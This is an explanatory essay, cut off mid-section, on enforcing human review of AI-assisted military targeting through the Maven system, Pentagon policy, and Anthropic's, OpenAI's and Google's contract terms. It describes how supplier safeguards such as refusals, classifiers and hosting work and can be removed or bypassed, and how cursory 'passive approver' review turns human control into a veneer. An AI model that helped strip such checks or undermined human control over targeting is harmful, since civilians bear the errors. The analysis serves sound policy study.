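# Enforcing human oversight of AI-assisted military targeting: restrictions in the AI model or rules in the organisation

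## How AI-supported targeting works and where human review fits

Military targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, pick the means, carry out the attack and check the result. Much of this work used to be clerical. Analysts watched hours of video, read reports and copied locations from one terminal to another. Since 2017 the United States has used software for a growing share of that work, and since late 2024 the software has included large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Israel and both sides in the war in Ukraine have reportedly used AI in targeting too.

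Most of this software is decision support, meaning that it finds, ranks or describes possible targets and people then decide whether to strike. Nearly everyone involved, from the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the current administration calls the Department of War) to its critics, agrees that a person must review the output before anyone uses force. They disagree about how to ensure that the review happens and is effective. Some favour restrictions that the supplier builds into the AI model, some favour the military's own training, procedure and discipline, and some favour rules imposed from outside the military. Judging between these approaches requires knowing where in a strike the software acts and where a person can stop it.

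### From sensor to strike

Targeting doctrines differ between countries. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarise several as four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing weapons, executing the mission, and assessing the effect. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones lead back to earlier ones. American staffs divide the middle of the cycle into more steps. An imagined target, a truck-mounted missile launcher beside a warehouse, illustrates them.

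A drone or satellite passes over the launcher, and a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in images) puts a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. The military wanted help with the volume of imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a commercial satellite firm's 2022 estimate that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. This is the first point at which a person can reject the model's output, but objects the model missed never reach the analyst.

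Somebody then nominates the launcher, which means proposing it as a target with a location, a description and a reason for hitting it. Software now does much of this. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have Maven generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the targets by strategic importance. A targeting officer can remove a target from the list.

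Staff then validate the nomination. They check that the object is what the nomination describes, that the intelligence is current, that striking it serves the commander's aims, and that it is not on the no-strike list, where the military records hospitals, schools and other protected places. Intelligence and targeting staff can send the nomination back. This validation is separate from the much smaller check at the detection stage, when analysts "validate" the model's labels. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that Maven can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries of them, so the validating officer may well be reading a machine-generated summary of the evidence.

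The next step is to choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, which is the harm expected to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. Maven ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and shows civilian populations on the same map. CSIS reproduces a list of Maven's baseline capabilities from Palantir, the data company that builds it. The list does not include the collateral damage estimate, but it is not exhaustive. Under the American method, specialists work through successive levels of analysis, changing the munition, fuze or angle of attack to shrink the danger area. If the expected harm still exceeds a threshold in the rules of engagement, a more senior commander makes the decision.

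A military lawyer advises on whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The lawyer's objection carries weight, but the commander makes the decision. One of Blanchard and Bruun's main worries about decision support is that people at this stage will rely on the software's output when they make legal judgments that the law assigns to them.

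The commander with authority over that class of target then approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects the detected target, compares the available weapons, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program. An aircrew can still call off an approved strike if the scene below does not match the briefing, but a crew launching a cruise missile has little information beyond the coordinates.

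In the last step, assessment, analysts study imagery from after the strike to judge whether the launcher is destroyed. According to Klare, Maven can now review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so an error in assessment can lead to a mistaken nomination.

### Maven and its language models

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that drew on 179 data feeds at Central Command (the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East) in 2024. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. All US combatant commands now use it, and Defense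 One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, supply chains and budgeting.

The language models sit in a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask it questions in plain English, have it analyse documents they upload, and build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief at the Pentagon's mapping agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and that they can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models bring a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the measurements behind those figures. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model on the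 classified networks where Maven runs. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and by May 2026 it had cleared eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks.

Language models change what a reviewer has to do. An analyst can check a yellow box around a truck by looking at the truck. To check a ranking of two hundred sites, or a paragraph explaining why a building is probably a headquarters, the analyst has to go back to the many reports and feeds it draws on. A well-written paragraph may also seem to need less checking.

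Faster targeting also reduces the attention people give to each decision, although the public evidence for this is thin. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison measured output but not accuracy, so it does not establish CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. Most of the people no longer needed may have been doing clerical work. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such tools, staff spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest on gathering data. But 3 percent of the time of 2,000 people equals 60 full-time analysts, three times the size of the new cell. Cukor was speaking loosely and about the period in general, so this is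 only a rough indication that the smaller staff meant less human judgment as well as less clerical work.

### The Iran campaign in figures

The largest known use of these tools was Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Two figures from the campaign recur throughout the debate, and both have changed as people repeated them.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing on 2 March that US forces had struck "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours", according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). In the passages quoted there, he did not attribute the targets to AI, and he spoke of months and in some cases years of planning against them. Two days later, according to The Decoder's summary, the Washington Post reported that Maven with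 Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. By August the two statements had been merged, and Caine's count of targets struck had become a count of targets the software chose. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Post for the claim that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" on the first day.

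CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists "13,000+" targets struck, and the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) repeats the total for 38 days of combat. Breaking Defense and Kane and Chaudhry both write of 13,000 strikes, but the official figure is for targets. Strikes and targets are different counts, since one target may take several weapons and one aircraft may hit several targets in a sortie. The White House lists about 10,200 sorties.

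The 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 340 a day. That fits the 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reports, from a CSIS estimate, for the period after the third week. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim in Manson's book that Maven has raised the possible rate to 5,000 targets in one day. That figure appears to come from applying the fivefold multiplier to the first day's 1,000 targets. It describes capacity, and the campaign's published counts are all far lower.

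The number of dynamic targets gets less attention but matters more for human review. Caine said on 8 April, in remarks carried by LatestLY, that more than 4,000 of the targets were dynamic, meaning that they emerged during the fighting and US forces dealt with them at once. That averages about one every 14 minutes, day and night, for 38 days. Several cells work in parallel, so this interval is not the time that any one reviewer had. The danger with dynamic targets is still haste. Staff could have taken their time examining a target planned months ahead, but the intelligence on it may be out of date by the day of the strike.

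It is not known how much of this was due to the software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct strike missions, "13,000 targets in 38 days". Classified use of the system rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance. Knowing how many targets the software nominated first, and how many of its nominations people rejected, would help more than any of the figures in circulation.

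### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public argument about AI in war has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Maven is a decision-support system. It can indicate what is there, predict what may happen and recommend what to do, but it does not carry out its recommendations. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon acts only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support is used in several phases and shapes the choice of target long before an attack.

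An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a launcher attacks the bus, whereas the same mistake by Maven causes harm only if a person acts on it. Any extra safety therefore comes from that person's review. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 13,000 nominations, or 130, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets 13 bad targets through, while one who catches none lets through all 130, the same number as an autonomous weapon with the same error rate. Blanchard and Bruun call such a reviewer a "passive approver" and note that the line between the two kinds of system can blur in practice.

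A rule against autonomous weapons does not prevent this, because its only test is whether a human intervened between activation and attack, and a single click counts as intervention. Even if a complete ban on autonomous weapons had been in force in February 2026, Maven could still have been used in Iran in the way officials describe.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy has the same gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, when he was deputy secretary of defense. The department last revised it in January 2023. The original text, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

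The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It is not a ban, and it does not guarantee that a human will approve every strike, though people often describe it in these ways. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego writes that these procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow for termination (Gallego, 2026).

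The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A guided missile fired at a site from Maven's list is one example. The definition requires that an operator select the target, but it doesn't address what evidence the operator uses or how long the decision takes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise notes that the directive has detailed protocols for missiles and drones but none specific to the use and testing of AI.

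A revision is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. No new text had been made public by early December, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. In his letter, Gallego asked how a faster process would protect human judgment, and Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, notes that the questions also covered targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself. That would close the gap in coverage but would not clarify the word "appropriate". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t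 Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What counts as review

If a signature is not enough, review must involve more than approval. It depends mainly on four conditions, and a reviewer who lacks any one of them can catch an error only by luck.

A reviewer needs enough time to look behind the summary, and some evidence that did not come through the same channel as the recommendation. Half a dozen people can stop the strike on the launcher, but if they all read the same Maven entry, their reviews are closer to one check than to six. Similarly, if a map is outdated, a second officer who consults it will confirm the first officer's mistake. Klare reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a school in Minab pointed to outdated maps. Stanley praises Maven for replacing eight or nine separate systems, between which people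 moved detections by hand. That work was tedious, but it forced analysts to look at the separate sources. With Maven, a reviewer can still open the underlying feeds but no longer has to.

Competence means knowing both the kind of target and the kind of mistake the software makes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) stresses that people usually take this understanding for granted, and argues that supervisors cannot detect a system's failures unless they know its inputs, its components and how it responds to change. The last condition is authority to refuse, which includes being able to refuse without damage to one's career and having the refusal stop the process. Manheim and Homewood use the term "veneer" of human oversight for automated systems in which a person is present to check a box but nobody designed the system to act on that person's judgment.

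The same paper distinguishes control from oversight. It defines control as operational, happening before or during an action and aiming to prevent failure. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them and changing incentives. An officer who can halt a strike exercises control, while an inspector who reads the logs a month later, or a committee that demands rejection rates, exercises oversight. The military debate tends to lose this distinction, and most people call both "human oversight". The difference matters in targeting because nobody can reverse a strike. Oversight can improve later reviews, but only control can save the people in a wrongly chosen building. Control still needs oversight, because without it nobody would learn that the reviewing officers had stopped reading what they were reviewing.

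### Where a requirement could be enforced

A demand for real review has to take hold somewhere, and there are four candidates.

The AI model is one place to enforce restrictions. Its maker can train it to decline certain requests, or run a second program that blocks forbidden answers. These restrictions affect only what passes through that model, so they would not change the yellow box around the launcher, which comes from a separate computer-vision system.

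The surrounding software can also enforce human review. Palantir, or whoever maintains Maven, can build in an approval gate, a step that holds a target nomination until an authorised person signs it. A stricter gate could keep the signature button locked until the reviewer has opened a source other than the summary, and could record how long they spent on it.

Procedure covers the rules the armed forces set for their own people: how many reviewers a targeting cell must have, what training they need, who hears objections, and what happens to an officer who approves a target without reviewing it. Directive 3000.09 counts as procedure, although it reads like law, because the Pentagon wrote it and can change it.

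Statutes and treaties take longer to make than other controls and are harder for a defence secretary to waive. They are also the furthest removed from the officer reviewing a target, so a legislature can find out how long that officer had only if someone closer to the strike recorded it.

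## The case for restrictions built into the model and its deployment

The company that makes an AI model trains it, chooses who may buy it, and often runs the servers it runs on. Each of these gives the company some power over what an army does with the model. The argument for using that power starts from the fact that a strike can't be undone. A restriction is therefore most useful if it works before the strike, but contract remedies mostly work afterwards. As the procurement scholar Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), a federal contractor who objects to the government's conduct must typically keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. Software can withhold an answer at the moment of the request, and Tillipman thinks such controls may prevent conduct that contract terms cannot.

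Supporters add that legislation is lacking. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI in late April. A company is also free to turn work down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that a supplier must obey the law but has no further duty to act against its conscience.

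The makers also claim to know best how their products fail, and the Pentagon has contracted them to share that knowledge. In July 2025 it signed prototype deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. An excerpt on the AI Now Institute's page on the contracts shows that they oblige the companies to forecast the risks of their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that this is a conflict of interest, and doubts that firms whose models have broken into other companies' networks during tests are fit to do this. Her objection is strongest when a supplier vouches for its product, and weaker when the supplier risks a large contract by calling the product unfit for a use. Even then, the supplier can benefit commercially.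 Tillipman notes that a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store.

### What each tool acts on

Suppose a targeting officer asks a language model to draft the nomination for the missile launcher beside the warehouse. The model's supplier can affect what happens next in five ways.

A model's maker can train it to refuse certain kinds of request by rewarding it for declining them until it also declines new requests that resemble them. Whether the model refuses depends on how it interprets the request. This tendency to refuse is part of the model, so it is present wherever the model is used. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise drone strikes when a reporter asked. But Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic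 in AI safeguards dispute* reported that by mid-February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove, for their unclassified Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

A classifier is a second program that reads the officer's request, or the model's answer, and blocks or flags anything in a forbidden category. The supplier can change it without retraining the model, so it is easier to tune for a military customer than the model itself. But it works only if it sits between the user and the model, and whoever controls the server can remove it.

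The usage policy is the supplier's written terms for the customer, and nothing in the software stops an officer from breaking them. The supplier's main sanction is to end the contract, but Tillipman points out that the forbidden use has already happened by then. Press reports suggest that the Pentagon's AI deals are "other transaction" agreements. If so, they fall outside the usual procurement rules, and the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. An integrator such as Palantir complicates enforcement, because the terms that bind the officer may be in a separate contract between the integrator and the model's maker.

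Where a model is hosted determines which of the other tools can work, though hosting restricts nothing by itself. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, distinguishes three arrangements in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026). If the model runs on the supplier's own cloud, or on a customer's servers with a live connection back to the supplier, the supplier can monitor use, update classifiers and suspend service. If it runs on an isolated ("air-gapped") network, the supplier can do none of this while the model is running, and the only restrictions left are those it trained into the model before delivery.

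Finally, the supplier can place staff with security clearances alongside the users. They might notice something no classifier is built to detect, such as an officer who never opens the reports behind a summary. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", so these staff can advise and report back but cannot block the launcher's nomination.

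### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic relied on its usage policy for the two limits that led to its break with the Pentagon. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, the company's chief executive refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely". Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included either use and that, to the company's knowledge, neither limit had delayed the military's adoption of its models.

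Amodei objected to using today's AI models in fully autonomous weapons, which is a narrower argument than much of the coverage suggested. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, Amodei described a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody has solved technically. A fully autonomous weapon has no reviewer to catch the resulting errors. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept.

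The premise has outside support. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested and warns that errors can cascade until a system misidentifies civilians as targets. But the argument from unreliability concerns the models of early 2026, and better models or better tests could defeat it. Amodei's other reason is the question of who would oversee a large force of drones with no soldiers deciding whom to shoot, which would remain even if the drones rarely missed.

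Amodei also conceded that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) that the company banned all "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. Claude was reportedly suggesting targets in Maven when the Iran campaign began two days later.

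So Anthropic's two limits did not restrict decision support. That is consistent with the concession but fits poorly with the argument from unreliability. If a model is too unpredictable to choose targets by itself, it is also too unpredictable to choose them for an officer who approves the list without reading it. Under that argument, decision support is acceptable only where a person actually reviews the targets, and neither of the limits Amodei defended covers the quality of that review.

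Weapons may not have been what ended the talks. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, which relies on one source familiar with the talks, reports that the Pentagon had been qualifying its pledges on both limits with phrases like "as appropriate", and offered on the last day to drop those words. It says the deal then failed because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans.

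### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on the same day, 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, lists three red lines: OpenAI's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions. These red lines have no exceptions, but the contract language quoted below them is more qualified.

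The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as that use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and writes many of the protocols, so these conditions add little that it does not already control.

Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so where no other rule demands human control over a given weapon, the clause forbids nothing. It prevents the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to break the Pentagon's own rules, which has some value, but it is much weaker than "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

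The contract comes closest to covering decision support in its clause on other decisions, under which the system may not "assume" high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval under the same authorities. Where policy reserves approval of a strike for a commander, a model that approved the strike on the launcher would break this rule. But the model could rank the launcher first of two hundred and write the justification without breaking it, even if the commander read only one line before signing.

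The contract then repeats the requirement in Directive 3000.09 that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment. The Pentagon already had this duty, but OpenAI benefits because the contract makes it an obligation to the company as well.

The remaining clauses concern surveillance. They require private information to be handled in line with the Fourth Amendment and a list of statutes and orders, and they bar "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March, after a public backlash, the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that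 Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe that provision was in the contract. A former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". The amendment did not change the weapons wording.

OpenAI claims that later changes to the rules cannot weaken these limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The quoted clauses only partly support this. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but the weapons clause refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. On an ordinary reading, that could mean whatever policy is in force when someone uses the system. Tillipman thinks nobody outside can assess whether later changes are excluded without the full text. The question now matters in practice because the White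 House ordered a revision of the directive in June. If OpenAI is right, its model stays under the 2023 standard whatever the new text allows.

Most of what OpenAI adds to existing law is outside the quoted clauses. The company says it hosts the models only in the cloud, keeps cleared staff involved and has "full discretion" over its safety stack, its name for the refusals, classifiers and monitoring around the model. It argues that this protects better than the approach of rivals who loosened their guardrails and relied on usage policies. The argument is fair because a classifier, unlike a policy, can stop a request. But OpenAI quotes no clause granting this discretion, and Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something lawful. Altman told staff that good models might keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which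 suggests that the answer depends as much on bargaining power as on the contract.

The Intercept obtained a contract version, released in September, that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not final. The 27 February contract has a section under the same heading, and the government has blacked out its text. The denials may well be accurate, but the draft still indicates that the Pentagon saw refusals as something to reduce through negotiation. OpenAI was among the eight suppliers in the Pentagon's May announcement, but neither side appears to have published any amendment to OpenAI's terms since 2 March.

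### What Google and xAI accepted

Google's April 2026 deal allows use for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. According to The Next Web, the contract states that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance within the United States, or for "autonomous weapons (including target selection)" that lack proper human oversight, and that neither is an intended use. The unusual phrase in brackets may only describe what autonomous weapons do, but if it covers target selection in general, Google's text addresses decision support more directly than anything OpenAI has published.

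Either way, the sentence has little force. Turner (2026), who resigned over the deal, points out in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that "should not" is not binding. Under another passage, quoted in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Google does not have "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Fortune (2026) describes the terms that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted as similar to Google's. That seems right about permitted uses, but Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its own.

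Less is known about xAI. In February an official told Axios that one of the three companies then negotiating over classified work had accepted "all lawful purposes", and Gioino identified it as xAI. Altman told staff he expected a competitor, presumably xAI, to offer in effect to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, is on the May list of suppliers whose tools the Pentagon will put to "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven took OpenAI's usage terms, but that is a guess. When Biddle wrote in September, the government had released a classified-network contract only for OpenAI.

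The case for restrictions set by suppliers has a serious problem. One company's limits constrain the Pentagon only if it cannot get a comparable model without them, and by May the Pentagon had several other suppliers.

### Does cloud-only hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI's most concrete claim is that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because the contract covers only models in data centres. It argues that such a weapon has to react at once and cannot depend on a link that an enemy may jam, so its model must run on the weapon itself (at the "edge").

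The conclusion holds for a drone that carries a large model on board and uses it for every decision. But engineers can split the work between the drone and the cloud. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones of the kind used in Ukraine that recognise targets with a small vision model on a very cheap computer and leave everything else to the cloud. According to The Atlantic, Anthropic rejected the cloud-only compromise when it came up in negotiations. The company reasoned that networks now link drones to data centres and that the military will always want its machines connected to the strongest models available.

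The usual definition of an autonomous weapon supports the same conclusion, because it doesn't depend on where the computing takes place. A model in a data centre could pick forty vehicles from surveillance reports and send their descriptions to forty drones, which would find and hit them using their own small vision models. If nobody intervenes after activation, the whole system is an autonomous weapon, even though the language model runs only in the cloud. Cloud-only hosting therefore prevents only one way of building such a weapon. The weapons clause has to deal with the others, but it applies only where existing rules require human control.

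Where the model runs hardly matters for decision support, because a ranked list of missile sites is just as useful if it arrives over a network a few seconds late. A cloud model can therefore produce target lists that officers approve without reading them. This could happen without breaching any published clause of OpenAI's agreement, because a human decision-maker would formally have approved each target. A source quoted by The Verge and repeated in Transformer adds that classifiers could not confirm whether anyone had reviewed a target before the strike.

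A supplier could write terms that cover this case. Turner drafted some for Google before the April deal, but nothing like them appears in the wording that has become public. The draft requires an identifiable person to form "an independent judgment" on each engagement. A system fails this standard if it produces recommendations too fast, or in too great a volume, for genuine evaluation, even if a human is nominally present. Company reviewers would look at the number of recommendations per reviewer, the time per decision and the design of the interface. A neutral auditor would check compliance, and the company would keep the ability to suspend service within 72 hours of finding reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Turner would rule out air-gapped hosting for any use that involves targeting.

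This is probably the best version of the supplier's case, because it addresses the weak point in decision support. It also requires the most from the customer. The number of officers in a targeting cell and the minutes they spend on each target are facts about the organisation, which the supplier would learn only if the Pentagon or the auditor passed them on. Turner's terms amount to rules for the military's own procedure, backed by the threat of withdrawing the model, and the Pentagon has objected to suppliers being able to make that kind of threat.

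### Guardrails for the military's own protection

Mieke Eoyang, formerly the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that the armed forces need restrictions to guard against misuse of their own systems. This argument does not require the military to accept a company's ethics. Eoyang agrees that some commercial restrictions make no sense in an army, such as those that discourage users from killing people, but sees a risk in removing all restrictions without replacing them.

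Eoyang describes threats from both outsiders and insiders. Chinese hackers have entered American systems with the stolen credentials of legitimate users, and an intruder who logs in with them gets the same help from the model as the real officer would. Among insiders, Edward Snowden needed years to learn the NSA's systems well enough to take its files, but an AI tool trained on military networks could show a disgruntled novice where the gaps are. Eoyang also worries about users whom a chatbot has led into delusion, including people who stand watch over nuclear weapons. The remedy would be models that block some requests, redirect others and alert the chain of command to a few.

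Eoyang's reasoning also applies to targeting, though Eoyang does not discuss it. Someone using a stolen login could add a false nomination to a list or move a real one down the ranking, and an officer who approves the list without reading it would never notice. A classifier that flagged odd requests from that account would help the commander as much as the people living near the false target. The demand that models be available for any lawful use does not rule out such a classifier, because none of this misuse is lawful.

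That makes it the easiest part of the case for the Pentagon to accept, but the least useful to a supplier that wants a say in how the military fights. Eoyang wants the Pentagon and the AI companies to develop such protections together, in line with the military's own values. If the Pentagon ran the classifiers itself and chose their categories, it would be just as well protected against a stolen login but no closer to adopting Anthropic's two limits.

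## The case for leaving oversight to the chain of command

A proper review of a target takes time, separate evidence, competence and the authority to refuse, and the armed forces control all of these. An AI company cannot add an analyst to a night shift or protect the career of an officer who sends back a proposed target. Supporters of leaving oversight to the chain of command therefore argue that the company should supply a working tool and let the military decide how to use it within the law. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the federal court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, the Pentagon considers judging which uses of an AI tool are safe to be its own job, not the supplier's.

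### Authority over force

American voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that funds them, but not the head of an AI company. If the company could decide which lawful operations its model may support, its owners would make part of a political choice about force, and voters could not directly reverse it. People who like Anthropic's two limits may accept that power, but it would also let another supplier refuse to help defend an ally it disliked.

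Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks, as Stanciuc reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Some suppliers agree. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that they might approve of the Iran strike and oppose the Venezuela operation, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC account that Techdirt quotes.

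The principle supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hegseth drew, because a company that declines to sell on certain terms does not command anybody. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument in court, saying the government can simply not buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs. A refusal to sell becomes something like a veto only when the buyer has no substitute, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

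This reply does not answer a narrower version of the argument. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military already depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The military does depend on such suppliers, as the Pentagon showed when it allowed itself about six months to remove Claude from its systems. During such a period, a supplier has leverage that it lacked when it signed the contract.

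### Legal duty and knowledge of the battlefield

The commander who approves the strike on the missile launcher already has legal duties. Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan or approve an attack must direct it at a military objective, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and refrain if they expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. These duties fall on people, so a commander cannot hand them to Maven or the maker of its language model. They also reach further than any supplier's terms, because they cover the use of the computer-vision system that first drew the box around the launcher and continue when a contract ends or the Pentagon changes supplier.

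Officers also know things that a supplier does not. Whether the launcher is a proper target may depend on the rules of engagement, that morning's intelligence, who works in the warehouse and where friendly troops are. Anthropic could not even see the questions that military users asked Claude, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

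A restriction can misfire when its makers have not planned for a particular user. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The order does not describe the prompts, but a disease agency presumably has good reason to ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to fit the model to the agency's mission. Anthropic could correct the mistake once it knew the context, but this took time, and a targeting cell watching a launcher that is about to move may have only minutes.

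### The fear of a tool that declines in combat

In a memo dated 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He based the government's case against the company on this danger.

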